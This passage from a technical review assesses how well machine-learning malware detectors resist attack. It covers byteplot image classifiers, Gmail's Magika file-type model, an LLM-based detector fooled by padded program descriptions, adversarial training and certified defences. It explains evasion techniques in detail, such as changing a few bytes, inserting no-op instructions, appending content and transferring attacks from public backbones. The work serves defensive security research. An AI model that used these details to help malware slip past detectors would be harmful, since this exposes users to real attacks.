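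Three of the five classifiers detected none of the generated logs, and a fourth detected about one in eight. The five classifiers' accuracies on real logs differ by less than 0.6 percentage points, so which classifiers would fail could not be predicted from those accuracies.

The radial classifier's perfect score may not mean that it is robust. It classifies an input by how close it is to the training examples, and gives nearly the same answer for every input that is far from all of them. If the generated logs were unlike the real ones and this default answer was "ransomware", the classifier would detect all of them without relying on any sign of ransomware in them. The overview also does not mention a working program that would produce such logs.

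### What a robustness test has to specify

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) reports that training a detector against one kind of attack gave it no reliable protection against a second kind, and concludes that robustness is a property of "the model-threat pairing". A test therefore needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows and is allowed to change.

In a white-box test, the attacker has the network's weights and can calculate how each change to the input affects the output. In a black-box test, the attacker lacks the weights but may be able to submit files and observe the answers, or to train a substitute network in the hope that files that fool it will also fool the real one. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) uses "grey-box" for cases in between, such as when the attacker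 knows which public network the detector was built on.

The permitted changes can be written as the set Δ(*x*) from the definition of robust features. If *f* is the classifier and ℓ measures how wrong its answer is, the worst-case loss is

$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}\ell\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, *R* is the share of files for which at least one permitted change produces an error. When every file must be left unchanged, *R* is the ordinary test error. In malware detection the attacker normally alters only malicious files, so for benign files Δ(*x*) contains only the option of no change.

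Researchers cannot try every permitted change, so *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) describes attacks as ways of estimating the maximum loss. The loss from any one attack is a lower bound on that maximum for the files tested, so one successful attack proves a weakness. A classifier that withstands a poor attack may still fail against a better one.

Attack results also depend on how success is measured. *Q-MALDetect* (El Maouaki, Izen and colleagues, 2026) counts only malware that the detector caught before the change, and reports the share that it then labels benign. If a detector catches 90 of 100 malicious files and an attack hides 30 of those 90, recall falls by 30 percentage points but the attack success rate is 33%. For a family classifier, success may mean only that the network names the wrong family, which does not get the malware past a detector. The false positive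 rate also has to be held constant, because a detector that flags every file would withstand every attack.

### Why a small change to the picture may match no working program

Tests on photographs usually let every pixel change slightly, because a person would still see the same object. The equivalent requirement for a program is that it still works the same way, and even a small pixel change may break it. For example, the two opposite jump instructions mentioned earlier differ by only one brightness level.

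Many altered pictures do not correspond to any file. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 equals 2.55 byte levels, but a byte can only hold a whole number. The three colour channels of a greyscale byteplot are identical, so an attack that changes them separately also creates a picture that no file could produce. Resizing makes the task harder, because an attacker has to find a working program whose bytes produce the altered picture after resizing.

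Adding a few bytes near the start of a file shifts all the later ones, so most pixels in its image may change even though the program behaves as before. The number or size of pixel changes is therefore a poor guide to how hard an attack would be to carry out.

Researchers have known about this gap since at least 2019, when *COPYCAT* reported that a malware-image classifier gave wrong results in 100% of cases under all but one of the general-purpose image attacks, but that none of the altered files could run.

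El Maouaki and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on one Linux malware detector. The detector turns the first 50,176 bytes of a file into a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, without resizing. Its network has three convolutional layers and a simulated quantum circuit, and was not pretrained on photographs. The researchers kept 100 malicious files out of the training data and used them for the attacks.

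Three white-box attacks on the pixels succeeded against 42.3%, 52.3% and 78.7% of the malware that the detector had caught. The most successful attack could change each pixel by up to twice as much as the others, so its higher success rate is not due only to a better method. Two other attacks inserted instructions that have no effect and rebuilt the file. These succeeded for 32.9% and 29.8% of the files that the software could rebuild. If it could rebuild 80% of the files, for example, the 32.9% rate would be about 26% of all files.

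El Maouaki and colleagues checked that every rebuilt file had a valid structure, and ran some rebuilt benign programs to confirm that the method worked. This is much stronger evidence than a pixel test, but it does not confirm that each altered malware sample still does its original harm. The 97.2% figure is the detector's training accuracy, so it does not show how well the network recognised new files before the attack.

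One of the two file attacks inserted instructions chosen at random, and the other had learned which to insert. The learned attack was no better, as the 3-point difference between them was within the variation between training runs. The researchers attribute this to the insertion shifting everything after it, a change of layout that they say mattered more than which instructions were inserted. This is bad for the detector because the attacker did not need to choose the instructions cleverly.

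### Changing fewer than 1% of the pixels

A study from San José State University, *Discriminative Regions and Adversarial Sensitivity in CNN-Based Malware Image Classification* (2025), includes one of the few tests of a pretrained network on altered malware images. It combines the 9,339 images of Malimg with 1,661 from 427 other families and covers five network designs. It also includes a version of one design, DenseNet, pretrained on ImageNet.

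The researchers altered test images by "salting", which randomly replaces pixels with those at the same positions in an image from the other class. They set the chance of replacing each pixel between 0.01% and 1%. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, this changes about 5 pixels at the lowest rate and 500 at the highest. Because the changes are random, the attacker needs no knowledge of the network. The researchers did not check whether any altered image matched a working program.

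According to the abstract, changes to under 1% of the pixels "drastically degrade accuracy". In one test, networks had to separate two malware families, VB.AT and Wintrim.BX. On Malimg alone, LeNet and DenseNet fell from around 80% accuracy to nearly 50%, which is no better than guessing. On the combined data, the same two designs fell from about 73% to 50%. The pretrained DenseNet and three other networks, however, kept their perfect accuracy at every rate of salting.

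The falls in accuracy may have little to do with salting. In the combined data, accuracy was the same whether the researchers had changed 0.01% or 1% of the pixels, which is odd if the altered pixels caused the errors. The falls may instead come from a change in the proportions of the two families. Malimg has 408 images of VB.AT and 97 of Wintrim.BX, so a network that always answered "VB.AT" would score about 81% on a test set with those proportions. The salted test set had equal numbers of both, because the researchers paired images until one family ran out. The same network would score 50% on that set, however many pixels had changed.

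In a second test, networks had to distinguish one malware family, Allaple.A, from benign files. The baseline is also a problem here, because the paper reports accuracy without salting only for benign images, so a network that called everything benign would get a perfect score. On Malimg, DenseNet was nearly perfect on the unaltered benign images. At the lowest rate of salting, its accuracy was about 50% because it called almost all the salted malware benign. It might have done the same with unsalted malware.

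Other results from this test are harder to dismiss, because accuracy fell as the rate of salting rose. On Malimg, the accuracy of the basic network and LeNet started at 100% and declined steadily. On the combined data, the pretrained DenseNet and three other networks were 100% accurate at the lowest rate, but their accuracy fell towards 0 as the rate rose. These networks were clearly sensitive to a few hundred changed pixels.

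The fall towards 0 still needs an explanation. The paper describes AlexNet, which scored 0 throughout, as "completely confused", but a network that couldn't distinguish the classes should get about half of a balanced two-class test right. A score near 0 means that it almost always chose the wrong class. The substituted pixels may have come from the other class and acted as evidence for it. An error in the labels could also produce a score of 0.

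The pretrained DenseNet was unaffected when separating two malware families but failed when separating one family from benign software. The study included no attack chosen to fool the model, so neither result estimates its worst-case loss.

The researchers also cropped the images and trained networks on one region at a time. Accuracy was usually higher for regions at the bottom left than for those at the top right. They suggest that the harmful content in malware is often near the end of the file, which appears at the bottom of the image.

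That could explain a difference between top and bottom, but not between left and right, because the bytes fill each row from one side to the other. Picture size may explain more, because small files make narrow pictures, and a crop that starts well to the right contains little or nothing of them. The origin of the crop coordinates is also worth checking, because the paper puts it at the bottom left, whereas common image libraries put it at the top left. If the cropping software used such a library, the most informative region would be the start of the file.

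Tănăsescu, whose Delft thesis discusses this analysis, adds that a network trained on one quadrant can learn only from that quadrant. Its success shows that the quadrant contains useful information, but the other quadrants may contain useful information too.

### Rotated, flipped and brightened pictures

Tănăsescu's network, like the other Delft networks, started from random weights, so these experiments do not test transfer learning. The network was at least 99.95% accurate on unaltered pictures, in both greyscale and colour. Tănăsescu then altered the test pictures and compared this network with a second one trained on a set in which a quarter of the pictures were altered.

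| Change to greyscale test pictures | Trained on unaltered pictures | Trained with altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated by 4° | 86–88% | 83–87% |
| Rotated by 10° | 48–49% | 69–73% |
| Rotated by 90° | 22–24% | 40–41% |
| Flipped left to right | 96% | 97–99% |
| Flipped top to bottom | 40% | 97–99% |
| Flipped both ways | 37% | 97–99% |

Rotating the images by 10° halved the accuracy. Accuracy was even lower for colour images rotated by the same angle, at 31% to 38%. Tănăsescu concludes that the network relies on where byte patterns usually appear in a file, particularly their position from top to bottom.

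Even a small rotation mixes bytes from distant parts of the file in each row of the image. At 4°, a row in a 224 by 224 pixel image rises by about 8 pixels at one edge and drops by about 8 at the other. For a 150,000-byte file, a vertical shift of 8 pixels corresponds to more than 5,000 bytes. The rotation also slants the horizontal borders between sections and usually leaves empty corners, which the network may never have seen in training.

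Tănăsescu acknowledges that no ordinary change to a program rotates its byteplot. The rotations test what the network relies on, and an attacker could not use them. The flips are meant to roughly approximate real changes. Turning the image upside down resembles reordering a program's sections, which need not affect how it runs. But a flip also reverses the rows inside each section and moves the header to the bottom. Reordering would leave the texture within each section intact, so a network might handle it better than the 40% result suggests. Tănăsescu warns that detectors are vulnerable to reordered sections but does not test this.

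Changing the brightness or contrast had almost no effect on accuracy up to a certain strength, after which accuracy dropped sharply. The thesis compares darkening an image to a simple encoding that scales every byte down and includes a small routine to restore the program when it runs. However, such a routine could not reverse the brightness change used in the experiment. Halving the values and rounding down turns both 116 and 117 into 58, so the original byte cannot be recovered.

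Training with altered images helped in most cases without reducing accuracy on unaltered ones. The colour network's accuracy stayed at around 95% or higher for every change of brightness and contrast. The greyscale network's did too, except when contrast was strongly reduced, which lowered it to just below 60%. The training recovered only part of the accuracy lost to rotation, and none of it at 4°.

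Tănăsescu also trained separate networks on one type of change each, and the benefit was mostly limited to that type. Training on brightness changes did not help with flips or rotations, and training on left-to-right flips helped only with left-to-right flips. However, training on rotations of up to 45° raised accuracy on upside-down greyscale pictures from 40% to 64%, and training on upside-down pictures also helped with pictures flipped both ways.

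The near-complete recovery on flips may be partly due to the data. Flips don't vary in strength, so the second network trained on exactly the changes used in the test. Cardeira found near-duplicates in the same project's data, so some upside-down test images may also have had almost identical upside-down counterparts in training. The same training could help less on more varied malware.

### Changing a few bytes in files sent through Gmail

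The most realistic recent test is in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025). It studied Magika, a neural network that Gmail uses to identify the file types of attachments. Magika is not a byteplot classifier and does not judge whether a file is malicious. It sends each file to a scanner that specialises in its type, so if it misidentifies the type, a malicious document can reach a scanner that is not designed to examine it.

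Google had published Magika, and Gmail used the same weights as the public version, so the researchers could carry out a white-box attack on a system in everyday use. They worked with Google, had permission from the Gmail team and sent the test files only to their own accounts.

The researchers altered only parts of a file that its format allows to vary, so that the file would still open or run. With at most 13 changed bytes, they fooled Magika in 90% of cases across seven file types, and with more changes they fooled it every time. Thirteen bytes are less than 1% of the 1,536 that Magika reads from each file. That is about the same share as in the San José tests, but here the researchers chose the bytes to cause an error.

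The 90% success rate is against Magika alone, not Gmail's whole defence. To show that the weakness mattered in practice, the researchers got one malicious PDF through Gmail, which meant getting past its other checks too. They confirmed that the altered files in this demonstration still did harm, but did not confirm this for every file type in the study.

Nasr and colleagues measure attack strength by counting the bytes changed, though they question this measure. Changing more pixels in a photograph makes the attack easier for a person to notice, but nobody looks at the bytes of a program, and malware with 1,000 altered bytes is as dangerous as malware with 10 if it still works. They count bytes anyway because a detector that fails after very few changes is evidently fragile and because the count lets them compare defences.

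They then tested attacks with the deployed weights kept secret. An attacker who had only a second model, trained in the same way from a different random start, succeeded in 35% of cases by changing 10 bytes. Attackers could raise this rate by training more substitute models and looking for changes that fooled all of them. Using a different network design or reading different parts of the file also reduced success, but attackers with enough substitutes overcame those measures.

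The fix Google deployed scrambles the input with a secret key before the network reads it. It uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally applies ten or more. Against this version, an attacker with large computing resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed in 20% of cases. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file. More rounds would have hidden the input better but substantially lowered the network's accuracy.

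This protects Gmail against attackers who rely on the public model. An attacker who obtained the private weights and key could still succeed, and changing enough bytes can cause errors even if the changes are random. The researchers also suspect that the method works because file types differ so much, and they are unsure whether it would suit harder tasks. The method looks poorly suited to a network pretrained on photographs, because scrambling the bytes would destroy much of the texture that the network's filters respond to.

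### Adding benign text to a description of the file

Basciano, Farina and Monteleone (2026), in *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection*, also tested an alternative to byteplots, using text descriptions of Windows programs. Their software analyses each program without running it and describes what it finds, such as imported functions, capabilities and readable strings. A new type of language model then reads the description and returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of generating text.

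The researchers turned the model's output into a malware score in several ways. One method combines the answers to 32 questions about specific behaviours. Another uses a small classifier trained on the model's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the description. Their main system, S1Mal, uses both. They set each method's threshold to allow at most 1% false positives on a separate set of benign files.

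They then padded the descriptions with lines typical of benign programs. The table shows the share detected among the 111 malicious files for which they had answers at every level of padding.

| Method | No padding | 5% padding | 25% padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 questions | 78.38% | 63.06% | 41.44% |
| Classifier on the embedding | 88.29% | 63.96% | 50.45% |
| S1Mal, both combined | 90.99% | 85.59% | 63.06% |

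Padding reduced the number of files the embedding classifier detected from 98 of 111 to 56. Most of the loss came with the first 5% of padding. The padding was not designed to fool a particular model, so a deliberate attack might lower detection further.

Even at 25% padding, the model reversed only 4.05% of its answers to the 32 questions. But many small shifts in probability added up and pushed the total score of many files below the threshold, so counting only reversed answers would have missed most of the padding's effect.

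The researchers also asked the model directly whether the program was malware. Padding of 25% did not reverse any of these verdicts. That stability is worth little, because in the main test the verdict caught only 8.82% of the malware at the 1% threshold, which left few correct detections for padding to reverse.

Basciano and colleagues added the padding to the description of the program, not to the program itself. An attacker would have to alter the file so that the analysis software wrote similar lines, and the test does not measure how hard that is. The results show that the score is sensitive to harmless-looking additions, but not how often an attack with working files would succeed. They also do not show how enlarging a file would affect a byteplot classifier, because enlarging it changes the image's scale and layout as well as adding content.

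### Does a public backbone help the attacker?

Chen's detector uses the public weights of Inception-V1 for every layer except the last. An attacker who knows this already has nearly the whole network. For detection, the part that remains secret can be reduced to a list *v* of 1,024 numbers, the difference between the last layer's weights for "malicious" and "benign", and one constant *c*. The detector flags a file if

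$$m(x)=v\cdot\varphi(x)+c>0,$$

where φ is the frozen network, or backbone. A change δ to the picture alters the score by

$$m(x+\delta)-m(x)=v\cdot\big(\varphi(x+\delta)-\varphi(x)\big).$$

The attacker can calculate the part in brackets exactly. If a malicious and a benign file produced identical values of φ, every possible last layer would classify them the same way. But a change can move φ a long way without affecting the verdict if *v* gives no weight to the direction of the move. So knowing the backbone gives the attacker a large advantage in principle, but only experiments can show how much it helps.

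Arakelyan and colleagues ran such experiments on ordinary images. They trained 352 classifiers on top of public backbones from 21 families, using four datasets and four fine-tuning methods, and made about 20,000 comparisons between attacked networks and substitutes. Their simplest attack used only the public backbone and altered an image to move its features away from their original values. It did better than a strong black-box attack that could query the target many times, and came close to white-box attacks. According to *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025), which includes the same study, this held regardless of the dataset, fine-tuning method or depth of the added classifier. Fine-tuning the backbone may therefore not remove the risk.

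The results for Magika support the same conclusion. An attack built on the public weights succeeded in 90% of cases when Gmail used those exact weights, but an attack built on one separately trained model succeeded in only 35%, with slightly fewer bytes changed. A model with a frozen backbone is closer to the first case, because most of its weights are identical to the public ones.

There are good reasons not to apply these numbers to malware images. Arakelyan and colleagues altered pixels freely and counted any wrong class as a success, while a malware writer needs a working program that the detector classifies as benign. The backbones in their study were also trained on photographs without the usual class labels, unlike the ImageNet networks in most malware papers. Even on ordinary images, robustness depends heavily on the data. *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*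 (2026) attacked fine-tuned networks on four standard image collections, and a ResNet's lowest accuracy under attack ranged from 6.53% to 65.09% across them.

Attacks that work on one model can also be unreliable on another. Arakelyan and colleagues cite earlier research which found it nearly impossible to predict whether a given altered image would fool an unseen model. In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) used changes developed on a substitute network to attack a random forest that detects malware from hand-built features. Changes made in a single step transferred better than those refined over many steps, which tended to overfit the substitute. An attacker who works only with the backbone could have a similar problem.

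Few tests on malware images come close to showing whether a public backbone makes a detector easier to attack. The pretrained DenseNet from San José was tested with random changes, so its public weights gave the attacker no advantage. Brosolo and colleagues used packed files, a realistic kind of alteration, but their network had no pretraining. El Maouaki and colleagues mention an older attack, ADVeRL-ELF, that evaded an image-based ResNet by inserting instructions that do nothing into Linux programs. The San José paper cites a 2024 comparison by Mekdad and colleagues, in which a small image network withstood functionality-preserving black-box attacks better than the raw-byte detector MalConv, but both did badly in white-box tests. None of these studies compares a detector on a public backbone with an otherwise identical one on a private backbone.

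No known study has made that comparison for malware images, though one may exist. The comparison would need at least three versions of the same network: one with frozen ImageNet weights, one fine-tuned from them, and one with weights the attacker has never seen. All three should detect about the same share of unaltered malware at the same false positive rate. The attacker would know the public backbone but not the added layers, and could make only changes that leave the program working. If the attack succeeded much more often against the first network than against the third, the public weights would be making the network easier to attack. If it succeeded equally often against all three, the weakness would lie in byteplots or in the training data, and keeping the backbone secret would not help.

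## Defences and what they have been shown to gain

Some defences change only the training data. Brosolo and colleagues added packed copies of their malware, and Tănăsescu added distorted images. Matching the classes by file size would also make file length less useful to a network. Other defences change how a detector reads a file, its training objective, or the features it receives. None of the studies that measured these other defences used networks pretrained on photographs. One tested an image classifier, and the rest tested detectors that read raw bytes or lists of features, so their results are only suggestive for a network like Chen's.

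### Reading a large file in patches

When an attacker appends data to a program, the original program takes up less of the resized picture. In *High-resolution Image-based Malware Classification using Multiple Instance Learning*, Tim Peters and Hikmat Farhat tested this in 2023 by enlarging malware to 100 million bytes, which makes a picture of 10,000 by 10,000 pixels. When that picture is resized to 224 by 224, a program that was originally 600,000 bytes occupies little more than the top row.

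Dividing the picture into patches avoids resizing, but the classifier then needs a way to combine the results from the patches. Peters and Farhat describe two earlier attempts. The STAMINA researchers divided benign pictures, which were larger on average, into patches and averaged the patches' scores. In 2019, He and Kim flagged a file if any patch looked malicious, and reported "devastating failure". They blamed this on features being split between patches and on having trained the network on whole pictures.

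Multiple instance learning trains on groups of items when only the group has a label. Here the group is a file, and nobody has to say which patches are malicious. Peters and Farhat drew every file 224 pixels wide and cut it into patches of 224 by 224 pixels, each holding 50,176 consecutive bytes. A convolutional network turned patch *k* into a list of 512 numbers, *h<sub>k</sub>*. Two small layers then gave each patch a weight, called its attention. Leaving out constant terms, the weights and their weighted sum are

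$$a_k=\frac{\exp\big(w\cdot\tanh(Vh_k)\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big(w\cdot\tanh(Vh_j)\big)},\qquad z=\sum_k a_k h_k ,$$

where the matrix *V* and the list *w* are learned. The weights add up to 1, and *z* always has 512 numbers, however many patches there are and whatever their order. A final layer classifies *z*.

At first, this method classified only 3% to 5% of enlarged files correctly. An enlarged file has about 2,000 patches, nearly all of them filler. Each filler patch had a tiny attention weight, such as 0.0003, but in some files these weights added up to over 80% of the total. Peters and Farhat therefore kept only the twelve patches with the highest attention, which is roughly the average number of patches in an unaltered file.

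The networks were tested on 1,000 files from Microsoft's competition dataset. Gated attention adds a learned factor that can suppress a patch.

| Network | Original files | Enlarged with zeros | Enlarged with random bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture, resized | 96.3% | 22.8% | 4.3% |
| Patches with attention | 97.3% | 94.0% | 84.5% |
| Patches with gated attention | 95.0% | 96.6% | 82.7% |

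The resizing network put every zero-padded file into one family, Lollipop, so its 22.8% accuracy is that family's share of the test files. The patch networks kept most of their accuracy. The gated network did slightly better on zero-padded files than on the originals, classifying 16 more correctly. The paper lists a separate training time for each condition, so those two scores may come from different training runs.

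Accuracy on unaltered files did not fall much, but using patches required more computation. Training took 43 minutes instead of 8, and graphics memory use doubled to 4.5 GB. Classifying an ordinary file took 4.7 milliseconds instead of 2.6, including preparation, and an enlarged one took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds.

The fixed width also keeps textures at the same scale in every file and prevents an added kilobyte from rearranging the rows. A network could still detect file length from the number of patches or from the padding in the last one.

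The attack was mild, though, because a defender could cut off appended zeros or random bytes before classification. Peters and Farhat expect appended benign programs or malware of other families to cause more trouble. An attacker can also exploit the limit of twelve patches, which hold about 600,000 bytes. Appending that much content with higher attention than the malware can push the malware out of *z* altogether.

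Peters and Farhat consider enlargement attacks so rare that the defence may not be worth the extra resources. They left transfer learning to future work, though it would be easy to add because each patch is already the input size of many networks pretrained on photographs.

### Adversarial training and what makes it work

Adversarial training minimises the worst-case loss defined in the last section, instead of the average loss on unaltered files. If θ stands for the network's weights, the objective is

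$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is an attack that searches the permitted changes to each training file for the one that most increases the loss. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered files. The two steps alternate, so the attack adapts as the network improves, but the network learns to resist only the changes that the chosen attack can find.

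Most small pixel changes produce an image that matches no working program, while inserting a few bytes can change most of the image. A network trained on changes of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel, for example, therefore learns to resist many changes that no attacker can make. It may still fail when an attacker inserts a single byte that leaves the program working, because every later byte shifts by one position. In compressed data, where neighbouring bytes differ by about 85 levels on average, this shift changes most later pixels by far more than 8 levels.

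Direct evidence from malware images is limited. Peters and Farhat report that COPYCAT also built attacks that appended content to files, and that training on the altered files cancelled the attacks' effect. This result doesn't show how well the retrained network would resist a different attack.

Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, studied what determines whether adversarial training succeeds. They trained more than 1,000 Android malware detectors, which took over six months. The detectors used yes-or-no features rather than images, either the long, mostly empty list from the Drebin detector or a shorter, denser one called RAMDA. Each attack could change only a limited number of features.

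The adversarial training used two kinds of attack. PGD and JSMA alter the feature list directly and may produce lists that no app could have. PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid are realistic because their changes correspond to working apps. PK-Greedy uses full knowledge of the detector, while EvadeDroid uses only the detector's output for each app submitted to it.

The table gives F<sub>1</sub> scores on unaltered apps, in per cent, so it shows how much the training reduced performance on them. The number of permitted changes differs between rows.

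| Classifier and features | Ordinary training | Against PGD | Against JSMA | Against PK-Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network, Drebin | 88.9 | 89.7 | 89.0 | 89.1 |
| Linear, Drebin | 86.1 | 72.6 | 82.5 | 85.1 |
| Decision tree, Drebin | 81.4 | 79.4 | 80.8 | 82.1 |
| Deep network, RAMDA | 82.8 | 81.5 | 81.3 | 82.6 |
| Linear, RAMDA | 71.3 | 51.8 | 54.6 | 70.9 |
| Decision tree, RAMDA | 79.5 | 63.8 | 72.3 | 77.5 |

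The deep networks lost almost nothing. The linear classifiers lost up to 19.5 points when trained against unrealistic attacks, but almost nothing when trained against PK-Greedy. Bostani and colleagues suggest that impossible examples shift a simple decision boundary so that it misclassifies real apps.

Training against realistic attacks did not always give the best protection, however. A deep network trained on Drebin features against PK-Greedy, a realistic attack, had a robust accuracy (the share of altered malware it still detects) of 63.6% against PK-Greedy but only 0.3% against EvadeDroid, the other realistic attack. The same network trained against JSMA reached 59.3% against PK-Greedy and 48.4% against EvadeDroid. On the denser RAMDA features, training against EvadeDroid protected deep networks and decision trees from both realistic attacks.

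Some outcomes of adversarial training were close to arbitrary. Of 240 detectors trained against JSMA, exactly half were more robust to the realistic attacks than those trained against PGD. One decision tree had a robust accuracy of 58.1% when training allowed 50 changed features, 18.8% at 55 and 49.2% at 60. A single good result is therefore weak evidence that the method will work under slightly different settings.

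Training against realistic attacks is also slow. PGD and JSMA need at most 0.09 seconds per example, while the realistic attacks need more than 200 seconds to produce an altered app. Bostani and colleagues cut this to about one second by working out in advance how each change to an app affects its features. Even then, training a deep network against PK-Greedy could take about 15 hours per pass through the data.

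Chen trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen network, and linear classifiers did worst here. The two cases are only roughly comparable, because Chen's layer uses 1,024 continuous measurements instead of yes-or-no features, but the result suggests that adversarial training would need to adjust the earlier layers too. Adversarial training would also remove much of the saving in computation, because every newly altered image would have to go through the whole network again.

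### Guarantees from voting over parts of a file

A certified defence proves that no change within a stated limit can alter a particular prediction, rather than relying on tests with known attacks. In *DRSM*, Saha, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe what they believe was the first such defence for static malware detection. It is built on the raw-byte detector MalConv.

DRSM divides the input into windows of *w* bytes. A version of MalConv sees one window at a time and votes "malicious" or "benign", and the majority decides. If an attacker changes *p* bytes in one unbroken stretch, the change can touch at most

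$$\Delta=\left\lceil\frac{p}{w}\right\rceil+1$$

windows, where the brackets mean rounding up and the extra 1 allows for a stretch that begins partway through a window. Each affected window can at worst switch sides, taking one vote from the winner and giving it to the loser. The prediction is therefore safe if the winner leads by more than 2Δ votes.

A hypothetical input of 2 million bytes is divided into 20 windows of 100,000 bytes. A change of up to 100,000 bytes can touch two windows, and a longer one of up to 200,000 bytes can touch three.

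| Malicious and benign votes | Windows the attacker can touch | Worst result after the attack | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 and 7 | 2 | 11 and 9 | Yes |
| 12 and 8 | 2 | 10 and 10 | No |
| 13 and 7 | 3 | 10 and 10 | No |

The proof doesn't depend on how skilled the attacker is or on whether the altered program works. It uses only the vote counts, so a file may get no guarantee even if no real attack could disguise it.

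DRSM was slightly less accurate than ordinary MalConv, at 98.18% compared with 98.61%. Its certified accuracy, the share of test files it classified correctly and with a guarantee, varied with how much the attacker could change and was at most 53.97%. Saha and colleagues also ran nine existing attacks, some of which fell outside the guarantee because they altered bytes in many places. Even the least robust version of DRSM resisted the nine attacks better than MalConv did, by 26.5% to 87.9% depending on the attack.

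The window count works when an attacker overwrites bytes or fills unused space at the end of the input, but not when the attacker inserts bytes in the middle, because an insertion shifts everything after it and may change any later window. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) uses a similar vote over chunks and offers certificates for both inserted and overwritten bytes.

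### Guarantees from deleting bytes at random

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, argue that many published attacks change more than one stretch of a file. Their certificate covers any combination of inserted, deleted and replaced bytes, anywhere in the file, up to a maximum number of changes. The detector makes many copies of a file, deletes most of the bytes in each at random, runs MalConv on what is left, and takes the majority classification.

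The reasoning is simplest for replaced bytes. Suppose each copy loses every byte with probability *q*, and an attacker replaces *r* bytes. With probability *q<sup>r</sup>*, a copy has lost all *r* of them, and is then exactly what the original file could have produced. So the attack can affect at most a share 1 − *q<sup>r</sup>* of the copies. If a share μ of the original file's copies voted for the winning class, that class keeps its majority as long as

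$$\mu-(1-q^r)\ge\tfrac12 ,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r^*=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\mu)}{\log q}\right\rfloor ,$$

where *r*\* is the largest number of changes covered and the brackets mean rounding down. A longer proof gives the same limit when the attacker can also insert and delete bytes. With *q* = 99.5%, a file with 80% of the votes is safe against 71 changes, and one with all the votes is safe against 138. In practice the detector estimates μ from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty.

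Huang and colleagues measured the trade-off on Sleipnir2, a collection of Windows programs. Setting μ = 1 in the formula gives the last column of the table.

| Share of bytes deleted | Accuracy | Median guarantee, in bytes | Largest possible guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | none | none |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
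| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

At least half of the files already have almost the largest guarantee that the deletion rate allows. A more confident network would hardly help them, so the main way to extend the guarantee is to delete more bytes, but deleting 99.9% of them lowers accuracy sharply. Accuracy fell more on a second collection, VTFeed, from 98.9% to 92.1% with a median guarantee of 22 bytes and to 86.9% with a median guarantee of 68 bytes.

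Attackers normally alter only malware, so the detector can give up some protection for benign predictions. Huang and colleagues changed the voting threshold and raised the median guarantee for malicious predictions on Sleipnir2 to as much as 582 bytes without losing accuracy. By the formula, this requires a threshold of about 5% or less, which is the share of a file's copies that must look malicious for the file to be flagged.

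Changing about a hundred bytes can be enough to evade a detector. When Huang and colleagues ran a commercial set of YARA rules on some of the VTFeed files, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule in 83% of the matches. The attack on Gmail's Magika usually needed no more than 13 bytes. But an attacker who can append 350 KB need not stop at 137 bytes, and UPX rewrites most of a file. Huang and colleagues also tried six published attacks with no limit on the number of edits. Four of them succeeded less often against RS-Del than against plain MalConv, but this evidence is experimental, since most of the edits went far beyond what the guarantee covers.

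A certificate does not remove shortcuts either. If a detector has learned to treat a packer's texture as a sign of malware, and that texture fills most of a file, the vote will strongly favour malware and the guarantee will cover large changes to the file. A benign program packed the same way would then receive a certified but wrong malware label. Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, but it still reflects any bias in the test set.

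### Would certificates work for image networks?

RS-Del needs only a classifier's outputs, so in principle the classifier could be a byteplot network pretrained on photographs. But at a deletion rate of 99.5%, a file of 250,000 bytes shrinks to about 1,250 bytes, which makes an image 32 pixels wide and 40 high. The network would have to be trained on thousands of these images, which retain little of the original layout. RS-Del also runs the classifier on the order of a thousand times per file.

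Robustness certificates designed for photographs are poorly suited to programs. Huang and colleagues cite a result in which a network classified 71% of ImageNet photographs correctly, with a guarantee that the classification would hold under any change of up to 127/255 in Euclidean distance, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. In a greyscale byteplot with one byte per pixel and three identical channels, changing a single byte from 0 to 255 moves the image by √3, or about 1.73, which is more than three times that limit.

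The latest of these studies, *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, April 2026), illustrates how a certificate can overstate robustness. Giri and colleagues smoothed a decision-tree classifier that uses 2,381 hand-built features of Windows programs. They removed random groups of features, added random noise to some of the rest, and took a majority vote over the classifier's predictions for 50 altered copies.

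Giri and colleagues then rewrote malware with pymetangine, the tool Brosolo and colleagues had used. The undefended classifier still caught 99.80% of the rewritten files and the smoothed one caught 99.86%, so this realistic attack left smoothing almost no room to improve detection. A clear difference appeared only after the researchers added artificial noise to the features. With noise in 40% of the feature groups, the undefended classifier caught 84.14% of the malware and the smoothed one caught 99.60%. However, the smoothed classifier had trained on similar noise, which a real attacker would not have to produce.

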